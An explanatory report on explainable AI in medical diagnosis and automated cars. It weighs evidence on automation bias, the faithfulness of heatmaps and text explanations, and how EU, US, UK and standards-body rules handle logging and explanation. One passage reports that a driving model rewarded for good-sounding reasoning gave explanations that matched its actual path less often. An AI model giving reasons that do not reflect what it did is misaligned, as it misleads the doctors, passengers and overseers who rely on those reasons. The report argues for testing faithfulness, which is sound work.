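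The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers with false AI findings of aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable when working without AI, but only 7 after seeing the AI's findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Experience seems to protect readers, although the two mammography experiments suggest the protection isn't always complete.

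Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not prevent this harm. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, reasoned worse when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect.

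Written reasons can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which readers took GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when it was wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people in a non-medical task switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. Among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience were better at telling the difference, with 51.1% switching when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

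### Gains and losses in the same average

An average can hide this problem. Suppose a hospital tests two displays for its pneumonia model on 200 X-rays. Doctors first diagnose every image without the model. Then one group sees the model's prediction, and a similar group sees the prediction with a heatmap. The model diagnoses 180 of the images correctly and the other 20 incorrectly.

| Correct diagnoses | Model right (180) | Model wrong (20) | All 200 |
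|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 140 | 14 | 154 (77%) |
| With the prediction | 160 | 6 | 166 (83%) |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 164 | 2 | 166 (83%) |

Both displays raise accuracy by 6 points, so a report that gave only the totals would rate them equally. But doctors with the heatmap reach the correct diagnosis in only two of the 20 cases where the model is wrong. To separate the two effects, let *G* be the gain in accuracy when the model is right, *L* the loss when it is wrong, and *a* the share of cases it gets right:

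overall change = *a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*

Without the heatmap, *G* is 20/180, or 11.1 points, and *L* is 8/20, or 40 points. With the heatmap, *G* is 13.3 points and *L* is 60 points. If the hospital lends the software to a clinic where the model is right only 70% of the time, the display lowers accuracy by 4.2 points without the heatmap and by 8.7 points with it.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, separated the effects of an AI's predictions and explanations. They asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes in 18 photographs of faces, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Thirteen also saw heatmaps and scores for parts of the face. They scored a change from a wrong answer to a right one as +1, from right to wrong as −1, and anything else as 0.

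| Average change per photograph | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| AI wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| All photographs | +0.056 | +0.031 |

The explanations made almost no difference when the AI was wrong. Compared with predictions alone, they may have had a small benefit for confidence, which rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong. But the researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of them. If *G* and *L* stayed the same and the AI were right 95% of the time, the average change with predictions alone would be +0.17.

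AI support can therefore bring a large overall benefit despite automation bias. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Studies that test only correct advice can't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports good results for explanations, but the advice was correct in every case, as the researchers acknowledge, so they could measure *G* but not *L*.

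### Similar cases, opposing arguments and medical concepts

The review of 51 studies found better results for explanations that make a doctor compare possibilities, including its only two positive safety results. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar earlier cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. A doctor who reads arguments for both heart failure and pneumonia has a reason to check the heart again, which a heatmap highlighting the lung doesn't provide.

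This is promising but not yet strong evidence. By the review's rules, studies with 10 to 19 clinicians have at least a moderate risk of bias, and the 2.1-point gain is not much larger than the differences heatmaps made in the bigger studies. A persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis could also mislead a doctor who had been right.

The best-designed study tested counterfactual images, which software edits until the model changes its answer. Researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see either these images or one of two kinds of heatmap, and the counterfactual group reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction. The review rates the study's risk of bias as low, but the participants weren't medical experts, and the results don't show whether the images help a doctor catch a mistake.

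Concepts in clinical language, like the spiculation score described earlier, give a doctor something specific to check. In a low-risk study at six hospitals, 46 clinicians found concept-based explanations of pregnancy scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. Seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts. In a separate study, ten radiologists found heatmaps for the same task hard to understand and of no clinical use. However, in a study with six clinicians, concepts and example patches raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The last three studies are too small to be conclusive.

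Making explanations agree with medical knowledge can also hide a fault. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to Shapley values to explain a model that recommends insulin doses. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers added penalties for anything that conflicted with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after their pre-lunch insulin was halved. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose. The specialists considered that wrong, and the revised explanation counted it as a reason for a higher one.

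He and colleagues changed the explanation but not the dosing model. Agreement with the specialists rose substantially, which shows that the explanations became more plausible. But if the model did lower the dose for the reason originally given, the original explanation was faithful and the revision concealed a defect.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10. In ten further tests with scrambled explanations, the benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. The clinicians evidently responded to what the explanations contained, so a wrong explanation can do harm even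 when the recommended dose is sound.

### Wrong explanations in a car that drives well

Passengers can often see whether an explanation is wrong. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, used this to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the driving. They showed 232 people simulated videos of an automated car that explained its driving in speech and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically and lawfully in all three, but in one it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, and in another it also described the wrong action, such as merging when it was braking.

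| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The explanations lowered confidence in the driving by almost half, although the driving hadn't changed. Confidence fell slightly further when the explanation described an action that would have caused a crash.

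Passengers may be right to trust a car less after it gives a wrong explanation. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misclassified the pedestrian, and it could misclassify something else next. But if the explanation has no influence on the car's path, as in OmniDrive, an error in it may reveal nothing about the driving. Passengers can't tell whether the explanation influences the path in their own car.

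The opposite combination, an explanation that raises confidence in a car that drives badly, is more dangerous. It is the equivalent of a persuasive heatmap on a wrong diagnosis. Kaufman and colleagues did not test it because their car always drove well. In the invented crash, a passenger who hears "Slowing for a pedestrian" can see that the crossing is empty and suspect a fault, but "Slowing for the crossing" would sound sensible and might hide the same fault.

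The effect may also be smaller outside the experiment, because seeing the same scene with three different explanations made the errors easy to notice. The participants were 23.6 years old on average and watched short videos. None had to take over a moving car, so the results may not apply to safety drivers.

The explanations people prefer can differ from the ones that help them, in cars as well as in hospitals. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they also heard what it was doing. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an online experiment that randomly assigned drivers to displays with more or less information, then asked about their confidence, comfort and trust. Such ratings can help a company learn whether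 people will accept its cars. To learn whether people notice faults, researchers would also have to show them a car that drives badly and count how many object or take control.

### Choices in designing the display

Recording a provisional diagnosis before consulting the AI makes it possible to see what the AI changed, and may also make the clinician less likely to defer to it. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own view first and treat the system's output as one piece of evidence. This may not be enough on its own, because the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and wrong predictions still reduced their accuracy. They might have done even worse if they had seen the prediction first, but the study had no group that did.

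The explanation can come before or after the AI's answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, then showed them a heatmap, followed by the AI's answer and its percentage confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback helped overall, but not when the AI was wrong, and it did not help students with images that contained an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was appropriate given its poor accuracy.

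A sensible default would be to show the AI's answer after the doctor makes a provisional diagnosis, and to open the explanation if the two disagree. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests asking the doctor why the AI's recommendation might be wrong, and the software could do this at that point. Asking for every scan would take time, and doctors would soon click through the question out of habit. But asking only when they disagree would miss cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, so the hospital should also have the software ask in a random sample of cases where they agree.

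Timing matters even more in a car. The alert in the Tempe crash came too late for any explanation to help the safety driver. A safety driver needs a short, early warning, and the car can give its reasons after the danger has passed. For passengers, *When2Talk* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which the car spoke at once, waited or stayed silent, and people rated whether this was appropriate and whether it interrupted them. A passenger who is reading may not want to hear about every routine stop, but will probably want a reason for a sudden one.

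Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each possible output, according to RSNA. This is reasonable, but wrong predictions still misled the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study, who saw probabilities. Clinicians can also easily mistake a score of 0.87 for an 87% chance of pneumonia. It means that only if about 87 of every 100 similar patients with that score have the disease. A hospital could display its own count instead, such as "70 of the last 100 patients here with this score had pneumonia". It should also show known gaps, for example that nobody has tested the model on patients with heart failure.

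To find out whether a display is safe, the hospital should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. In the worked example without heatmaps, the model got 20 cases wrong. Doctors got 14 of those cases right on their own and six right after seeing the model's output. Suppose they changed nine answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The rate of harmful changes is then 9 out of 14, or 64%.

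Counting only the final answers would give a different result. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. By that definition, up to 14 of the 20 cases could be automation bias, including five in which the doctor was wrong before seeing the AI's suggestion.

The count also has to include enough errors. If a model is wrong on 5% of scans, a hospital has to collect about 2,000 scans to get 100 errors. Adding difficult cases to a test would produce errors faster, but readers who notice many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The hospital could use such a test to choose between displays, then keep recording readers' provisional diagnoses for a sample of ordinary scans to check that choice in routine use.

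## Comparing a system with the legal and technical standards

Laws and technical standards can call for three things that help trace a decision: a record of what the system did, an explanation of its output, and evidence that the explanation is faithful. Many of the main rules for medical and driving AI call for a record, and several call for some kind of explanation. As of December 2026, none of them requires a company to test whether its explanations are faithful.

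### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two lists. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as deciding which emergency patients need help first. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Software that reads scans usually falls under Annex I, because the EU's medical device rules require such an assessment for most diagnostic software.

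The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Article 12* in the Future of Life Institute's annotated online copy of the Act. Products already on sale when the duties take effect are largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so in 2030 a hospital could still be using an X-ray model that doesn't keep the logs required of newer systems.

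Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the Act's three purposes for these logs: to help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to help the manufacturer monitor it after sale, and to help the organisation using it monitor its operation. A log could arguably serve all three purposes without holding enough information to trace one diagnosis. To trace the invented X-ray that scored 0.42 for a lung nodule, an investigator needed the raw score, the threshold and the model version, which Article 12 does not list. However, the article calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which a regulator could reasonably read as including these fields for a diagnostic model.

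The article's only list of minimum fields applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. According to the Future of Life Institute, these logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, the company's draft compliance notes, mistakenly applies the list to every high-risk system.

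The AI Act requires manufacturers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. In the invented nodule case, a CT scan revealed the tumour eight months after the X-ray, so the hospital could have deleted the log two months earlier without breaking the Act. National laws on medical records often require hospitals to keep the scan and the report for years, but they may not cover a score that never entered the patient's file.

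*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions aren't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from confusion over who should check a result, or from inadequate checks. The school bus incident in Austin supports this, since the decisive event was a remote agent's wrong answer. A hospital log would have an equivalent gap if it included the AI's score and the final report but not the doctor's reading before seeing the score.

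### What the Act says about explanations

The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the people using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The manufacturer's instructions have to describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't clearly oblige a manufacturer to explain individual outputs. If the product comes with heatmaps, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that they reflect what the model used. The Act also requires a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias.

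Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) treats the Act as giving patients a legal basis for asking about AI medical recommendations. This seems too optimistic for most diagnoses, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. The right would probably cover a patient whom triage software sent to the back of the queue, but not the patient whose X-ray scored 0.87 for pneumonia.

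Ankolekar is right that the Act doesn't define a meaningful explanation, but an explanation of the system's role doesn't have to describe how the model works internally. "The software flagged your X-ray, and the doctor saw the flag before prescribing antibiotics" would explain much of that role, and anyone with the audit trail could check whether it was true.

Cars are also in Annex I, but in a separate section with aircraft and other products that have their own approval systems. The Act's logging and transparency duties don't apply directly to these products. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. This avoids putting every automated car through two overlapping assessments. A car's recording duties therefore come from type approval, including UN Regulation 185 and its DSSAD once they take effect. These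 rules don't require an explanation of the car's actions.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same section of the Act as cars. If this became law, the Act's logging duties would apply to an X-ray model only through later changes to the medical device rules.

### Access rights under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already lets people ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. For a patient, this probably includes a stored score of 0.87, whoever made the final diagnosis. But a hospital can't provide a score it didn't keep, and the GDPR doesn't require it to log every output.

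The GDPR gives people a stronger right when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. They can then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

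The court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that the company could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

No other law discussed here comes as close to requiring faithfulness. An explanation that names reasons the system didn't use doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. The court's suggestion amounts to reporting the result of a counterfactual test, which an outsider can check by rerunning the system. However, the court didn't require such a check, and a true counterfactual can still mislead. A hospital could truthfully tell the patient with a pale patch in each lung that removing the left patch would hardly have lowered the score,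 and the patient might wrongly conclude that that patch was irrelevant.

The ruling may not help many patients, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may weaken their claim to an explanation. In 2023, however, the same court had held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it. A patient might argue that the software's flags are also automated decisions if the doctor accepts nearly all of them without examining the scans, but it's uncertain whether a court would agree. The patient would also need good records of how often the doctor disagreed with the software.

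### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, some software for doctors is not regulated as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance finalised in January, explains the four conditions such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

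The invented X-ray model fails the first condition and remains a device, regardless of how clear its explanations are. The review condition therefore matters mostly for software that works from text and test results. In one FDA example, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with one recommended diagnosis. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software if the diagnosis follows clinical guidelines and a professional reviews it. If the software also analysed the scan to produce the findings, the agency would still oversee it.

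To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and patients, the inputs needed, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and which data and clinical studies the developer used. The output should also point out facts that matter for the particular patient, such as missing or unexpected values. A developer can meet the condition in another way.

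The "basis" of a recommendation can mean its justification or its cause. For a program that matches a patient to the criteria in a guideline, the guideline is both. The guideline a language model cites may be only the justification, in which case a doctor who checks it hasn't reviewed the cause. The FDA wants the software to identify the inputs behind a recommendation, but a list of inputs doesn't show which of them affected it.

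The guidance also says that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their design meets the condition. Such a test can show that doctors understand the stated basis and have time to review it, but not that the basis is faithful.

Software for urgent decisions fails the review condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can fall outside the device rules in practice, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. This fits the evidence that doctors follow wrong suggestions, although many did so in experiments where nothing was urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision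 counts as time-critical, and lists AI among the subjects the guidance neglects. The FDA does, however, mention AI as one of the methods a developer might have to describe.

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for AI that is still regulated as a medical device. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached an output. They aren't binding, and "when available" lets a developer leave out the logic if the model is too opaque to explain. They also don't describe a way to test whether the device actually reached its output by the stated logic.

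### The end of the federal model card

US health-record software has had its own disclosure rule since January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to let users see 31 facts about the tool. These included who built and paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

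The federal health-IT office, ONC, is abolishing the model card requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarises the original proposal, which would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health software. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's (2026) *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model card. According to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, about three weeks from now. Developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools under the certification programme.

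ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. This objection seems right. Low readership among doctors is a good reason not to show them the card during an appointment, but a weak reason to stop producing it. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review.

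A model card could never explain an individual output, and the rule didn't require a log, but the card helped explain why a system responds as it does. If a sepsis alert missed a child, a card showing that the developer had trained and tested it only on adults would give the investigator somewhere to start. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, though a large hospital group is in a much better position to do so than a rural clinic.

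Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record when staff reverse a system's output, and gives an example from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. In a trial of AI-assisted approval of treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%, which can be calculated only if the two decisions are recorded separately.

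### IEEE 7001, ISO/IEC 24970 and the ethical black box

Technical standards can go into more detail than laws, but companies don't have to follow them unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The IEEE published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, in 2022. It defines levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It doesn't prescribe a minimum, but a developer or buyer can use it to specify the levels a new system should reach or to assess an existing one.

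Unlike the levels for investigators, which mostly concern logs, the levels for users mostly concern explanations. At level 1, users get a manual with examples of how the system behaves, and at level 2 they get interactive training. At level 3 they can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

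Level 4 answers are the easiest to check. If a passenger asks what the car would do with a van close behind, an engineer can simulate that situation and compare the result with the answer. Level 3 answers concern causes, so checking them requires a counterfactual test. The draft that Winfield and colleagues described defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action. By this definition, an unfaithful explanation isn't transparent. But the levels depend on which functions the system offers, so a car that always answers with a convincing guess might still get credit for level 3 if the assessor doesn't test the answers.

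ISO/IEC 24970, a forthcoming international standard for logging events in AI systems, describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* still lists it as a final draft. A companion European draft, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the version of that draft that went to national standards bodies for comment in May.

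The European draft could have legal effect, because under the AI Act a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers how to implement logging, monitoring after sale, and what the instructions should tell users. Companies are also expected to use risk management to identify which events are worth logging. This is sensible for a standard that has to cover everything from hiring software to medical scanners, but it leaves much of the choice to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that doesn't consider a new threshold risky might not log it, and the investigator of the 0.42 score would then lack the most important fact. Neither draft is about testing explanations.

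In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. A later draft standard for social robots, such as those that assist people in care homes, adds control decisions to the record and covers near misses as well as accidents. This is broader than the UN's DSSAD, which saves detailed data only around set triggers. The ethical black box remains a research proposal, and no law requires it by name. Any reason it stored would still need testing, as with level 4 of IEEE 7001 for investigators.

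### The UK regulator's cancer example

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a detailed model of a good explanation in *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*. In the example, a hospital uses a neural network to look for tumours on MRI scans. Because the network is opaque, its designers add two kinds of heatmap. The radiologist receives a probability and a highlighted region, and passes them to the oncologist with information on the system's accuracy. The oncologist shows the patient the highlighted scan and explains how confident the doctors are and how the result fits with the other clinical evidence.

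The patient also learns who is responsible for the diagnosis and what happens next. They receive details of the training data and steps to prevent bias in a leaflet, an email or an app. Staff receive training on the system's limits and should critically examine whether a result rests on appropriate logic.

The hospital can easily verify much of this explanation, such as the accuracy figures against test results and the name of the responsible doctor against its own records. The weak part is the reason given for the prediction. The ICO says the maps highlight the abnormal regions and give radiologists a clearer understanding of the clinical basis for the prediction. This assumes that the map marks the regions the network used, and that the network used the tumour in those regions rather than something else there. No step in the example checks either assumption. A hospital could follow the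 whole procedure with Guided Backprop, whose maps stayed the same when researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers.

Instructing staff to examine the logic doesn't solve this, because they have only the map to examine. Surgeons often leave a small metal marker in the tissue after a biopsy. Suppose the network has learned that these markers tend to accompany cancer. The map highlights the area around the marker, where the tumour also is. The radiologist agrees with the location, and the oncologist and patient find the map convincing too. "The software recognised the tumour" is then a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because the network was responding to the marker.

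The example would be better if the hospital or its supplier ran the randomisation test on its own network and scans before using the maps, and if a technician edited the scan when a diagnosis was disputed. Suppose the original scan scores 0.91, removing only the tumour lowers the score to 0.88, and removing only the marker lowers it to 0.25. The high score required the marker but not the tumour, which the heatmap could not have shown. The patient may still have cancer, and the biopsy is much better evidence of that than the software. But the hospital would know not to rely on the software for patients who haven't had a biopsy.

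The ICO suggests that information about accuracy and safety may help to reassure patients, which is reasonable if the figures are good and come from similar patients. An untested heatmap also reassures patients, but without evidence that the system is accurate or safe. The guidance isn't binding, and the UK amended its data protection law in 2025, so a hospital shouldn't treat the ICO's example as proof that it complies with the law.

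### How the rules compare

The table lists what each rule or standard requires. "No" in the last column means that the rule or standard doesn't require evidence that an explanation is faithful.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Record? | Explanation? | Evidence of faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes, kept for at least six months | Yes, of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision, for most listed uses | No |
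| EU AI Act, medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Yes, kept for at least six months | Information to help users interpret outputs, but no right for patients under Article 86 | No |
| GDPR | In force | No general log, but a right to stored personal data | Yes, for solely automated decisions with serious effects | No, but the explanation must describe what the system actually did |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Yes, in the DSSAD | No | No |
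| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, not binding | No | Yes, the basis of a recommendation, for software outside the device rules | No |
| FDA transparency principles | Published, not binding | No | The logic, when available | No |
| US model card rule | Ends on 28 December 2026 | No | Facts about the model, not about single outputs | No |
| ICO guidance | Published, not binding | Documents on design and use | Yes | No |
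| IEEE 7001 | Published, voluntary | Yes, at the levels for investigators | Yes, at the higher levels for users | No, though its definition calls for honesty about causes |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, voluntary | Yes | No | No |
| Ethical black box | Research proposal | Yes | Control decisions, in the later draft | No |

### Should the law require faithfulness tests?

The argument for requiring tests is that the other rights depend on them. A patient can't effectively contest a diagnosis, and a doctor can't sensibly overrule one, if the stated reason played no part in producing it. Requiring explanations without testing them may make matters worse, because it gives companies an incentive to produce whatever satisfies readers. For example, rewarding NVIDIA's driving model for good reasoning alone made its explanations read better but match its path less often.

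One objection is that there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Tests can give conflicting results for the same method, as they did for Grad-CAM, and a test that removes one reason at a time can miss reasons that act as backups for each other. A law that set a pass mark on any one of these tests might force companies to optimise for a bad measure, and the law would be slow to change.

This is a good argument against a pass mark, but not against disclosure. The AI Act already requires makers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy and the measures they used, without fixing one measure for every product. A similar rule could require a company that offers reasons for individual outputs to name the test it ran, the control it used and the result. Companies would still choose tests that make them look good, but regulators could limit this by specifying a basic test for each kind of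 explanation. For heatmaps, the test could be realistic edits with a control, and for driving models it could be reversing and paraphrasing the text.

Testing also costs money, though computing is often a small part of the cost. If a supplier makes ten edits, including controls, to each of 500 scans, and a radiologist spends 20 seconds checking each edit, the checking takes about 28 hours. Testing a driving model on 1,000 scenes, with three versions of the text for each scene and 20 runs of each version, takes 60,000 runs. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds per run, so one processor could finish in under two hours, although preparing and checking the edited text would take much longer. These costs are small compared with those of a clinical trial or a fleet of test cars.

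The cost of testing would be harder to justify if a supplier had to repeat everything after each minor update. A regulator could ask for the full test when a model is retrained and a smaller one when only the surrounding software changes. Small companies might also respond to the rule by removing their explanations. Removing the heatmaps shown to doctors may do little harm, since they added little or nothing to accuracy in the better trials. But investigators and developers would lose a useful tool, because even an imperfect explanation can help them decide what to test first. The rule should therefore perhaps apply only to explanations that companies present to doctors, patients or passengers as the reason for an output.

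An independent laboratory could run most of the tests described so far without seeing the model's weights or training data, because they need only the ability to change an input and see the new output. Companies may object that the tests would expose trade secrets, but the laboratory could work under a confidentiality agreement, and the company would have to publish only the method and the result. Tests that edit a chain of thought need more access, which the leading commercial providers currently refuse to give.

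In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse an explanation just by declaring the information secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure could work for a crash or a missed tumour. The regulator's experts could run the edited inputs on the company's model and report whether the results support the stated reason.
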